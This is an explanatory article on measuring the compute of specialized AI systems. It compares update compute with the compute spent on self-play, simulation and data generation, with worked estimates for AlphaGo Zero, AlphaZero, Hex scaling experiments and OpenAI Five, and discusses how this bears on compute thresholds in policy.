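# Compute spent on simulation, self-play, search and data generation in specialized AI

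## What counts as the compute cost of an AI system

In AI, compute is the arithmetic that computers carry out to build or run a system. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Researchers use compute to compare systems from different years, companies use it to budget, and in the 2020s lawmakers began using it to pick out AI models for closer attention. The figure they quote usually describes training, the stage in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve.

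People had already written the text that early language models learned from, so most of the computing behind those models went into adjusting their parameters. Specialized systems often have no such ready-made data. A Go program that learns from its own games has to play them first, and someone has to calculate the molecular energies that a chemistry model learns to predict. If a developer reports that such a system took 10²² FLOP, the figure is ambiguous unless the developer says whether it includes the computing used to produce the data.

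### Running a model and training it

A neural network is a long list of numbers, its parameters, arranged in layers. To run the network, a computer multiplies an input by the first layer's parameters, adds up the results, and repeats this with the results at each later layer until the last one produces an output (the forward pass). Training adds two steps. The computer compares the output with the right answer and works back through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass). It then changes every parameter slightly to reduce the error (the parameter update).

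The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs has four parameters. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 8 operations. The backward pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs to continue the calculation, and how the error depends on the four parameters. Each of these takes another 8 operations. The total is 24, or six operations per parameter, compared with two for simply running the layer. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on AI models for Earth observation, contains the same derivation for a layer of any size. Updating the parameters adds a little, but developers normally process a large batch of examples before each update, so *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by the research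 group Epoch AI, mostly ignores it.

Running a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 2ND FLOP, and training it on them takes about 6ND. Tokens are the small pieces in which data passes through the network, such as word fragments in a language model. A network with 10 million parameters needs 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to process a billion tokens and 6 × 10¹⁶ to train on them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a language model nearer to commercial size, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which 6ND comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

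The rule is a shortcut that leaves out attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others around it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, also left it out because it typically took under 10% of the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) checked the shortcut against a fuller calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The shortcut gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the fuller calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%. For convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition and board games, 2N is far too low because they apply the same few parameters repeatedly across an image or a board. Epoch AI's guide recommends counting connections instead of parameters for these networks. If a developer freezes some parameters and trains only the rest, each frozen parameter takes about four operations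 per token rather than six.

### Estimating from the hardware

The other common method starts from the machines:

compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed in FLOP/s × utilization

Utilization is the share of their theoretical top speed that chips reach in practice. It is always well under 100%, because chips wait for data from memory or from each other and some calculations have to happen in order. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis that popularized both methods, assumed 33% for graphics processors (GPUs) and 17% for ordinary processors (CPUs), based largely on the company's own experience. For language-model training, Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60%.

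Epoch AI's worked example is Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model. OpenAI disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 GPU-days on V100s, Nvidia chips that peak at 125 trillion FLOP/s each. At an assumed 30% utilization, the total is 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models for which both were possible and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is small given that people argue about factors of ten. Estimates are less accurate when developers disclose less. In *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it expects the figure to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" for a factor of 10 and "speculative" for a factor of 31.

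That agreement holds only when both methods describe the same work, though. The formula 6ND covers only training updates unless the user adds other terms. The hardware formula counts everything that ran on the chips, including any games or simulations, without separating them. It also misses work done elsewhere, such as on a university's CPU cluster. Two correctly calculated figures for the same specialized system could therefore differ by a factor of a hundred.

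### Six kinds of compute

It helps to split a project's computing by purpose.

| Kind of compute | Example |
|---|---|
| Updates | Forward and backward passes that adjust the parameters |
| Data generation that depends on the current model | A Go program playing games against its latest version |
| Data generation that does not | Quantum-chemistry calculations on a list of molecules |
| Preprocessing and database search | Looking up the relatives of a protein in sequence databases |
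| Search when the finished system is used | A chess program exploring lines of play before it moves |
| Experiments and discarded runs | Small trial versions, failed ideas, models nobody released |

The first row is update compute, and the next two rows together make up generation compute. Erben and colleagues separate the two generation rows by whether the product keeps its value outside the training run that produced it. A Go position whose recommended move came from an earlier version of one network is of limited use for training a different network. A table of molecular energies, however, will be useful to any chemistry model for years, so it is hard to say which model's total should include the compute used to make it. Including all of that compute in the totals for a dozen models would count the same calculation twelve times, but leaving it out of every total would omit an enormous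 amount of computing.

The same algorithm can fall under different headings. A chess program's search through possible moves is data generation when the program learns from the result during training, but the same search is part of use when the program runs it in a match.

Experiments are the kind of compute most often left out, and the omission is deliberate. Epoch AI recommends against counting the runs in which researchers tweak a design, partly because someone reproducing the system needs only the final design, and partly because developers seldom report them. Erben and colleagues also leave them out, comparing them to earlier research that every new model builds on. Excluding experiments is reasonable for comparing finished models, but it can badly understate what a project consumed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated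 that final training runs took 9.6% of research-and-development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and over roughly the following year 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. The remainder went to experiments, synthetic data (training data that a program or model produces), basic research and unreleased models. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the gap in FLOP is probably narrower. All three companies also sell broad commercial models, so their shares are only weak evidence of the split at a chemistry or robotics group.

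### The total-to-update ratio

The ratio of all the compute used to make a system to its update compute measures how much a count of updates alone leaves out. The ratio would be 1 if updates accounted for all the compute. The numerator excludes search in the finished system, because that search is part of using the system.

When a model generates its own training data, the ratio follows from the costs already given. Suppose it takes k forward passes to produce one training example, and the developer then trains on that example e times. Generation costs 2Nk and the updates cost 6Ne, so

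total-to-update ratio = (2Nk + 6Ne) / 6Ne = 1 + k/(3e)

A model that generates each example in one pass and trains on it once has a ratio of 1.33. If the developer discards nine of every ten examples, k rises to 10 and the ratio to about 4.3. Tree search, in which a program explores many possible sequences of moves before choosing one, raises the ratio much further. With 1,000 forward passes per example the ratio is 334, and the per-move figures that Erben and colleagues give for the Go program AlphaGo Zero imply a ratio above 500. Training ten times on each of those 1,000-pass examples would lower the ratio from 334 to about 34.

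The shortcut fails when a physics simulator or a chemistry program produces the data, because the compute needed for each example then does not depend on the size of the network. The ratio can take any value, and the simulator's compute has to be counted separately. Developers rarely publish their experiments, so ratios calculated from public figures are usually lower bounds. A high ratio does not mean a large project, since a tiny network with a ratio of 500 can use far less compute in total than a language model with a ratio of 1.1.

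### From core-hours to FLOP

Scientists who run simulations usually report compute in core-hours, where one core-hour is one processor core running for one hour. Converting core-hours to FLOP again requires the hardware formula, with assumptions at nearly every step.

A server core that runs at 2.5 billion cycles per second and can complete 16 operations on 64-bit numbers per cycle has a peak speed of 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 1.44 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per hour. At the 17% utilization that OpenAI assumed for CPUs, it performs about 2.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per hour. A simulation campaign of one million core-hours therefore uses roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

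That last figure is uncertain. An older core might manage 8 operations per cycle and a newer one 32, and utilization could plausibly be 5% or 50%, depending on the program. Combining the pessimistic values gives 3.6 × 10¹² FLOP per core-hour and combining the optimistic ones gives 1.4 × 10¹⁴, so the central estimate could be off by a factor of six or seven either way. Cloud companies add to the confusion by renting "virtual" processors, often two to a physical core. A conversion like this can show that simulation used a hundred times more compute than the updates, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the two used equal amounts.

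### Why a FLOP is not always a FLOP

Even with a perfect conversion from core-hours to FLOP, two jobs with the same FLOP count can differ in price by a factor of more than a hundred. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI accelerator (a chip built for neural-network arithmetic), performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, it would perform the 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of that million-core-hour campaign in about 55 hours. Renting it for that long would cost about $165 at $3 an hour, the upper end of the range that Denain and Wu assume for a newer chip. The million core-hours cost $20,000 at an assumed two cents each.

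Much of the gap comes from number formats. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant digits and a 16-bit number three or four. Simulations in physics and chemistry often need the long format because small rounding errors accumulate over many steps, while neural networks can use the short one. Chips process short numbers much faster. By Epoch AI's averages for hardware in use in 2021, a typical GPU reached about 10 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, 65 trillion in 32-bit and 366 trillion in 16-bit. An hour of 64-bit simulation on such a chip therefore counts as about a thirty-fifth as many FLOP as an hour of 16-bit training at the same utilization.

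The usual convention counts any addition or multiplication as one operation, whatever its precision. OpenAI used this rule in 2018, as quoted by the research project AI Impacts, and the European Commission and Epoch AI do the same. The rule works fairly well for comparing training runs, where the number format hardly matters. According to Erben and colleagues, models trained with equal FLOP in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic end up nearly equally good. It works much less well for adding simulations to training runs. Weighting operations by energy instead would change the totals drastically. For one experimental design with one-bit parameters, Erben and colleagues calculate that it would reduce the 6 in 6ND to 0.16.

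Matching the letters of two protein sequences, applying the rules of a board game and checking a step in a logical proof consist largely of integer arithmetic and comparisons, so a strict count of floating-point operations would leave out much of this work. Heim and Koessler avoid the problem by referring to "operations" of any type, and Epoch AI's database lists integer operations for some older models.

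Many programs spend most of their time moving data to and from memory rather than calculating, which leaves the chip partly idle. Database searches can do this, and language models do it when they write text one token at a time. Denain and Wu therefore assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own attempts, than for ordinary training on existing text. As a result, generation can take up a much larger share of a project's chip-hours and budget than of its FLOP.

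### Compute as a stand-in for capability

How compute is counted matters for policy because several governments have adopted compute thresholds, amounts of compute above which a law imposes duties. Proposed international agreements would also use thresholds, either to impose duties or to impose a ban. Thresholds use compute as an indirect measure of risk because nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, whereas a developer can estimate its training compute in advance. For language models, researchers have also found scaling laws, which are fairly regular relations between training compute and how well the model predicts text. Heim and Koessler reason that compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Each of these correlations is loose, so they call compute a very crude proxy and would use a threshold only as a first filter.

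The proxy was developed around systems that used most of their training compute in pre-training, the long first stage of learning from existing data. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, a joint piece by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, puts pre-training at 90–99% of total training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Counting only the compute used for updating the model gave nearly the same total as counting everything that went into the finished model, so the exact definition made little difference at the time.

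Narrow systems fit this scale poorly. Heim and Koessler say that AI tools for a single biological task, such as predicting protein structures, generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models. They add that the evidence for scaling laws in that area is thin and that data quality matters much more. A threshold low enough to catch these tools would also catch many ordinary research groups, while a high one would miss the tools however good they are at their task.

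How far a narrow system falls below the compute threshold depends partly on who counts the compute. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size*, an experiment in measuring training runs from outside, points out that present thresholds rely on developers' own reports. An agreement between rival nations would need independent estimates. An inspector would probably start with how many chips were used, for how long, and how busy they were. Suppose a game-playing program has an update compute of 10²² FLOP and a ratio of 500, and all its self-play ran on the same accelerators. The inspector would estimate 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the developer, applying 6ND in good faith, would have declared 10²².

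## Self-play in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

A total-to-update ratio of 500 is realistic for a game-playing program. AlphaGo Zero came close to it in 2017. It plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. An earlier program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, AlphaGo, learned partly from records of human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only by self-play, that is, by playing against copies of itself. After three days of training, it beat the 2016 version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

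### How the program learns from its own games

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes the current position and the seven before it as input. It outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first. Training then repeats four steps.

1. Before each move, the program runs a tree search made up of 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves through the tree explored so far. It favors moves that the network considers likely, moves that have led to good positions, and moves that the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the program runs the network on it once, adds it to the tree, and uses the new win estimate to adjust the averages for all the moves on the way there.
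2. The program counts how many simulations passed through each available move. For the first 30 moves of a game it picks a move at random in proportion to these counts, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the move with the highest count.
3. When the game ends, the program scores the board by the rules. For every position in the game it stores the proportions from the search and the name of the winner.
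4. The computer trains the network on stored positions, so that its move probabilities come closer to the search proportions and its win estimates come closer to the real results.

The improved network then guides the next round of searches. This works because searching finds much better moves than the network does alone. Silver and colleagues rated the finished program on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. It scored 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The same network without search scored 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo. During training, the search uses about 1,600 forward passes for each position in every game, and the network learns to predict the search's result in one pass.

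Training on human games would have taken far less compute, since the games don't have to be generated. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games from KGS, an online Go server, with a total-to-update ratio of about 1. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

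### Deriving the ratio

Each simulation takes about one forward pass, and training on a position costs as much as three. For s simulations per move, G positions generated in self-play and T positions trained on (counting repeats),

self-play compute / update compute = (s × G) / (3 × T)

The ratio of self-play compute to update compute does not depend on the network's size, as long as the same network is used for self-play and training. The ratio of total compute to update compute is one higher.

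DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The larger run lasted about 40 days and used a network of 40 blocks, most of them containing two convolutional layers. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in that run and trained on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or 6.35 billion positions. These figures don't include the average game length, but a blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, uses 211 moves, which would make 6.12 billion positions generated. If each of the 1,600 simulations per move takes one forward pass and training on a position takes the equivalent of three, the ratio of self-play compute to training compute is (1,600 × 6.12 billion) / (3 × 6.35 billion), or about 514.

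A forward pass through the larger network takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, calculated from the network's design. A typical layer applies 256 filters at each of the board's 361 points, and each filter covers a 3 × 3 patch in 256 channels, so the layer takes 2 × 361 × 9 × 256 × 256 = 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP. The network has 78 such layers, and the others add very little. The shortcut of two operations per parameter doesn't suit convolutional networks and would give only 9 × 10⁷ FLOP.

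| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 20 blocks | 40 blocks |
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Positions generated, at 211 moves per game | 1.03 billion | 6.12 billion |
| Positions trained on | 1.43 billion | 6.35 billion |
| Self-play compute | 2.7 × 10²² FLOP | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Update compute | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
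| Self-play / updates | 385 | 514 |

The smaller run has a lower ratio because it trained on each position about 1.4 times on average, compared with about once in the larger run.

These results agree with the per-move figures from Erben and colleagues, who put self-play at 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move and training on that move at 10¹¹. The network above gives 5.3 × 10¹³ and 1.0 × 10¹¹. Erben and colleagues describe the difference as "2 orders of magnitude", normally a factor of 100, but their figures differ by a factor of 540. Using the phrase instead of the figures would underestimate self-play compute by a factor of more than five.

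### What could change the estimate

The ratio is proportional to the average game length, which may be less than 211 moves. AlphaGo Zero resigns games it is clearly losing, which saves the compute for the remaining moves. It sets its resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of the games it resigns were winnable, and it checks this by playing 10% of games to the end. Those games can last up to 722 moves. If the average were 150 moves, the ratio would be about 365.

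After each move, the program also keeps the part of the search tree below that move, including the simulation counts. If the 1,600 simulations include those carried over from the previous search, each search needs fewer new network evaluations. With half of them carried over and an average of 150 moves per game, the ratio would be about 180. The larger run also used a transposition table, which recognizes positions the search has already reached through a different order of moves, so the program can reuse their evaluations. Simulations that reach the end of a game need no network evaluation, because the rules determine the winner.

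Testing new networks added about 4% to the 29 million self-play games. After every 1,000 updates, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far, again with 1,600 simulations per move, and replaced it in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55%. Over 3.1 million updates, that comes to 1.24 million test games. DeepMind also used the network from the smaller run to tune the search settings for the larger one. Counting the whole smaller run as part of the larger one would add another 8%, though compute estimates usually leave out such experiments.

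None of these corrections comes close to making self-play a small part of the compute. It is harder to decide whether all of it should count toward one network. Erben and colleagues would count the games toward the network that played them, because the positions are much less useful to any other network. But Silver and colleagues reused the final 2 million games from an earlier run to train four networks and compare their designs. Two of the four used the older AlphaGo's type of layers. A stored set of games can evidently train several networks, even if each would learn more from fresh games of its own.

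### Checking the ratio against AlphaZero's hardware

In December 2017 DeepMind followed up with AlphaZero, which uses almost the same method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, with 800 simulations per move. DeepMind dropped the test matches and always used the latest network for self-play. The self-play games ran on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's own AI accelerators, and training ran on 64 second-generation TPUs, a ratio of about 78 self-play chips to each training chip.

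The preprint gives enough other figures to calculate the number of operations. In chess, a search of 800 simulations took 40 milliseconds, or 20,000 positions per second. A machine with four TPUs handled 80,000 per second, so each TPU apparently ran one search at a time. If all 5,000 TPUs were busy for all nine hours of training, they generated about 4.05 billion moves. Spread over 44 million games, that is 92 moves per game, counting each player's moves separately, which is a plausible length for a chess game. The network trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or 2.87 billion positions in total. The same calculation works for the other games, although only the shogi speed can be checked this way.

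| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Time per search | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms |
| Implied moves per game | 92 | 113 | 146 |
| Self-play / updates | 377 | 251 | 285 |

The implied game lengths and the ratios are upper limits, since chips are never busy all the time. The implied 146 moves per game for Go also suggest that the 211 moves assumed for AlphaGo Zero were too many. At 146 moves per game, the ratio for AlphaGo Zero's larger run would be about 356.

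The ratio of chips is lower because each self-play chip did more work per second than each training chip. In chess, the 64 training TPUs processed about 88,500 positions per second. Each position took as much arithmetic as three forward passes, so each training chip did the equivalent of about 4,150 passes per second, compared with 20,000 for a self-play chip. Multiplying 78 by the ratio of these speeds gives 377 again. Google built the first TPU only to run trained networks, using fast 8-bit integers, whereas training needs more precise numbers. Training chips also have to combine their results after each batch, and some may have spent time waiting for new games.

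The number of training chips is uncertain. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Science* a year later, lists 16 second-generation TPUs instead of 64, which raises the ratio of self-play chips to training chips from 78 to 312. Google mounted these chips on boards of four, so the two papers may describe the same hardware, as 64 chips in one and 16 boards in the other. The training times for chess and shogi fit that explanation, since they stayed at 9 and 12 hours, but the time for Go rose from 34 hours to 13 days. An inspector who knew only how many TPUs a developer had used for each job could therefore be wrong about the split by a factor of four if one of the counts was in boards rather than chips.

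Self-play doesn't need specialized chips. According to DeepMind (2018), a first-generation TPU runs a trained network about as fast as a Titan V, an Nvidia graphics card on general sale.

The AlphaGo Zero paper gives the hardware used for training (64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers), but the number of self-play machines has to be estimated. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that the three-day run used 1,595 machines with four TPUs each, which would have cost about $3 million to rent at the public price in March 2018. This assumes that each search used a whole machine. However, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both ran 4,000 Go simulations per second in a search, and AlphaZero seems to have needed only one TPU to do so. If AlphaGo Zero also needed only one, the estimate falls to about $750,000.

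### How published estimates count the games

Two of the best-known compute estimates include self-play without drawing attention to it. The first is OpenAI's 2018 analysis, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. It estimated AlexNet's training compute at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). Multiplying by 300,000 gives about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. This is about half the estimate above, which is reasonable agreement given that OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two or three. It is also more than 200 times the update compute, so it must include the self-play games.

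Without the self-play games, AlphaGo Zero's compute is only what its updates used, about 7 petaflop/s-days. That is 1,300 times AlexNet's total, not 300,000 times. AlphaGo Zero would also no longer be the largest system in the analysis, since OpenAI estimated 79 petaflop/s-days for a neural translation system. AlexNet learned from existing photographs, so it had no generation compute to count. Much of the measured growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero therefore comes from the switch to a method in which the program generates its own data. Including the games is still the right choice for measuring how much computing a result took, but the 300,000-fold increase is a poor measure of growth in update compute.

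The second estimate is in Epoch AI's database. *Tracking large scale AI models* names AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master as the first models trained on more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. The next model at a similar scale, Google's chatbot Meena, came out in 2020. AlphaGo Zero exceeds 10²³ FLOP only if the count includes self-play, though Epoch AI's general instructions for counting operations cover only the updates. Following them literally would give 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/160 of that threshold.

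People who wanted to reproduce AlphaGo Zero at home treated the network updates as negligible. In *Zero performance*, a discussion on a mailing list for Go programmers, one participant estimated how long the 29 million games would take. The participant added no time for training, because it could run in parallel and the games took much longer.

### Cheaper self-play

Later programs reached similar strength with far less compute. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, an open-source version of AlphaZero for Go, became superhuman after nine days on 2,000 GPUs, or 18,000 GPU-days. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, surpassed it after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or under 570 GPU-days, about a thirtieth as much. Wu, who assumes a longer run for ELF OpenGo, estimates a 50-fold reduction.

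A program's training compute can fall by a factor of 50 while self-play still accounts for nearly all of it, because some methods reduce the compute for both self-play and updates. KataGo begins with a small network and moves to larger ones as it improves, which reduces both by the same proportion. It also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board, so it learns more from each game and needs fewer games and updates. Varying the length of its searches does change the ratio of self-play to updates. KataGo makes a full search on only some of its turns and a quick one on the rest, so it finishes more games with the same compute. However, it learns its move probabilities only from the full searches, so the quick ones add to the compute used for each position it records for that purpose.

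Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero, runs self-play and training on separate machines. Volunteers run self-play on their own computers and send the games to a central server, and the project trains the network on a small number of machines. Measuring only the training machines would miss most of the compute.

### Exchanging training for search

A trained program can also make up for less training by searching more during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search this takes in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board with an unbroken chain of pieces. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty without changing the game.

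Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from one layer with one neuron to eight layers with 1,024 neurons each, and all searched 64 positions per move during training. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, played them against each other in matches of 1,024 games, and converted the results to Elo ratings. An existing program, MoHex, can play perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, which gave the ratings a fixed upper limit. The training took around 500 GPU-hours on gaming cards.

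Between beginner's play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, so a network trained with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9 × 9 board needed nearly 120,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board. Results from small boards also predicted those on larger ones fairly well.

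Jones then took networks trained for the 9 × 9 board and varied the search during play from 1 to 512 positions per move. With ten times the training compute, a program could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much search, down to the minimum of one position.

Which option uses less compute depends on how much the program will play. Suppose training takes C units of compute and all the program's future moves would take P. With ten times the training, the total changes from C + P to 10C + P/15, which is lower only if P is more than about 9.6 times C. Heavy training makes sense for a program that will play constantly. Someone who needs only a few strong games, or who has limited compute for training, would do better to train less and search more.

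Jones's compute figures also seem to leave out self-play. The largest network has about 8.4 million parameters between its layers, and training it on the maximum of 2 billion positions at six operations per parameter takes 1.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which matches the limit Jones lists for the 9 × 9 board. If the program used each position once, adding the 64-position searches would multiply the total by about 22. This correction would not affect the exchange rate of 10 to 15, because every run used the same search size. It would change the break-even point, because C would be 22 times larger and P would have to grow with it.

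The exchange rate may not hold far outside the experiment. Jones measured it for one game on one board size, and warned that the smooth relationship between compute and strength might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Elo ratings also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, which is not true of every game. The experiment was also small. Even counting self-play, the largest Hex run would have used about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the estimate for AlphaGo Zero.

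## Training in simulators for games and robots

AlphaGo Zero spent almost all its compute on tree search, since applying the rules of Go takes very little. A simulator for a video game or robot has to calculate how every character, leg or finger moves before the network can learn from the result, often on CPUs separate from the GPUs that train the network. Most systems trained this way also run the network only once per step, compared with 1,600 times per move in AlphaGo Zero. Their total-to-update ratio therefore depends mainly on how much compute a simulated step takes compared with running the network, and on how often training reuses each step.

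### How OpenAI Five learned Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling one character, try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions, receives a score for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. It trained entirely through self-play, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

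Three groups of machines did most of the work. Their numbers varied over the ten months of the project.

1. Between 80,000 and 172,800 CPUs ran the games. Every fourth frame, or 7.5 times per second of game time, each game sent out a description of what the heroes could observe, about 16,000 numbers for each hero.
2. Between 500 and 1,440 GPUs ran the network on these descriptions, in batches of about 60, and sent back an action for each hero.
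3. Between 480 and 1,536 GPUs, the optimizers, trained the network. They received a new piece of each rollout (the record of a game in progress) after every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play. After every 32 updates, they published a new version of the network for the second group to use.

OpenAI reduced the computing needed to run the games. It ran them at half speed on CPUs, because each machine could then handle slightly more than twice as many. It also gave the network numbers instead of images, partly because drawing every frame would have required many times as much computing.

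### What the 770 petaflop/s-days cover

OpenAI announced in 2019 that its Dota program had "consumed 800 petaflop/s-days" and played about 45,000 years of Dota. A later paper by Berner and colleagues gives 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, up to the match against the champions. According to an appendix, the 770 covers only the optimizers. They calculated it by multiplying the number of updates by the number of optimizer GPUs and by the operations each GPU performed per update. They estimated that the optimizers accounted for roughly 30% of the cost in dollars.

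The FLOP used by the other machines have to be estimated. OpenAI Five trained on each step about once, so it needed one forward pass during play for every forward and backward pass in training. A forward pass takes about a third of the compute of the two together, so play adds about 260 petaflop/s-days to the 770 used in training. An estimate based on the 45,000 years of play, with ten heroes per game and 159 million parameters, gives about 390 petaflop/s-days. This is probably too high because the network was much smaller for the first two months.

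The games ran on 80,000 to 172,800 CPUs for 180 days of training, which comes to 350 to 750 million core-hours. At 2.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per core-hour, that is roughly 100 to 200 petaflop/s-days. The total would be half that if OpenAI was counting virtual processors, which is likely because it rented the machines from Google Cloud.

| Work | Share of cost | Estimated compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
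| Updating the network | 30% | 770 |
| Running the network in games | 30% | 260–390 |
| Running the games | 30% | 100–200 |
| Coordination, testing and other overhead | 10% | Not estimated |

The total-to-update ratio is therefore about 1.5 to 1.8 in FLOP but 3.3 in money. The GPUs that played the games cost as much as the optimizers but did only a third to a half as much arithmetic, probably because they worked in small batches and had to return results quickly. The CPU figure is the least certain. A core-hour could represent six times as many operations as assumed, and then the games might have taken more compute than the updates.

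The comparison between OpenAI Five and AlphaGo Zero depends on whether the compute spent playing games is counted. For updates alone, OpenAI Five used about 110 times as much compute (770 petaflop/s-days against 7). In total, AlphaGo Zero probably used more, since OpenAI's 2018 analysis put it at about 1,700 petaflop/s-days and OpenAI Five's total was perhaps 1,100 to 1,400. Berner and colleagues adopted the method of that 2018 analysis to make comparisons easier, but the 2018 figure for AlphaGo Zero includes self-play and their figure of 770 doesn't. This mismatch can carry over into databases. Epoch AI enters a training compute figure directly if a paper reports one, and a reader could easily mistake the 770 for a total.

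The 770 petaflop/s-days also include work that other teams would count as experiments. OpenAI changed the game version and the network's size and inputs more than 20 times during training, and each time it transferred the existing network instead of starting again. It later trained a second network, called Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun took 150 petaflop/s-days of optimizer compute and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. About four-fifths of the 770 therefore went to training that anyone repeating the project could skip.

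### Simulator cost and reuse

Let S be the operations needed to simulate one step, F the operations needed to run the network on it, and e the average number of times that training uses the step. An update costs 3F for each use, so

total-to-update ratio = 1 + (S + F) / (3Fe)

A more detailed simulator raises the ratio, while a larger network or more reuse lowers it. In OpenAI Five, F was about 3.2 × 10⁹ FLOP for ten heroes. Rerun's training speed implies that each CPU ran roughly one game, so a step took about 0.27 seconds of CPU time, or 1.8 × 10⁹ FLOP. With e = 1, the ratio is 1.5, consistent with the estimate from the machine counts. With a network ten times larger playing the same game, the ratio would be about 1.35.

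Training on the same experience repeatedly can slow learning and limit how good a program gets. Berner and colleagues tested this in small training runs by cutting the number of simulators to a half, a quarter and an eighth while keeping the same optimizers, which then trained on each step more often. Using each step two or three times could halve the speed of learning. With an eighth of the simulators, each step was used about six times, and the program never got as good as a simple hand-written one.

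Reusing data can therefore lower the ratio while raising the total cost. Suppose OpenAI Five's training cost 100 units, with 60 spent running the games and the network that played them. Using every step twice would halve those 60 units, so the same number of updates would cost 70. If learning then took twice as many updates, training would cost 140, or 40% more than without reuse, even though the ratio in money would have fallen from 3.3 to 2.3. The tests covered only about the first week of training, so reuse might slow learning by a different amount later.

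Training also slowed significantly when the data came from a network about eight versions out of date, a delay of only a few minutes.

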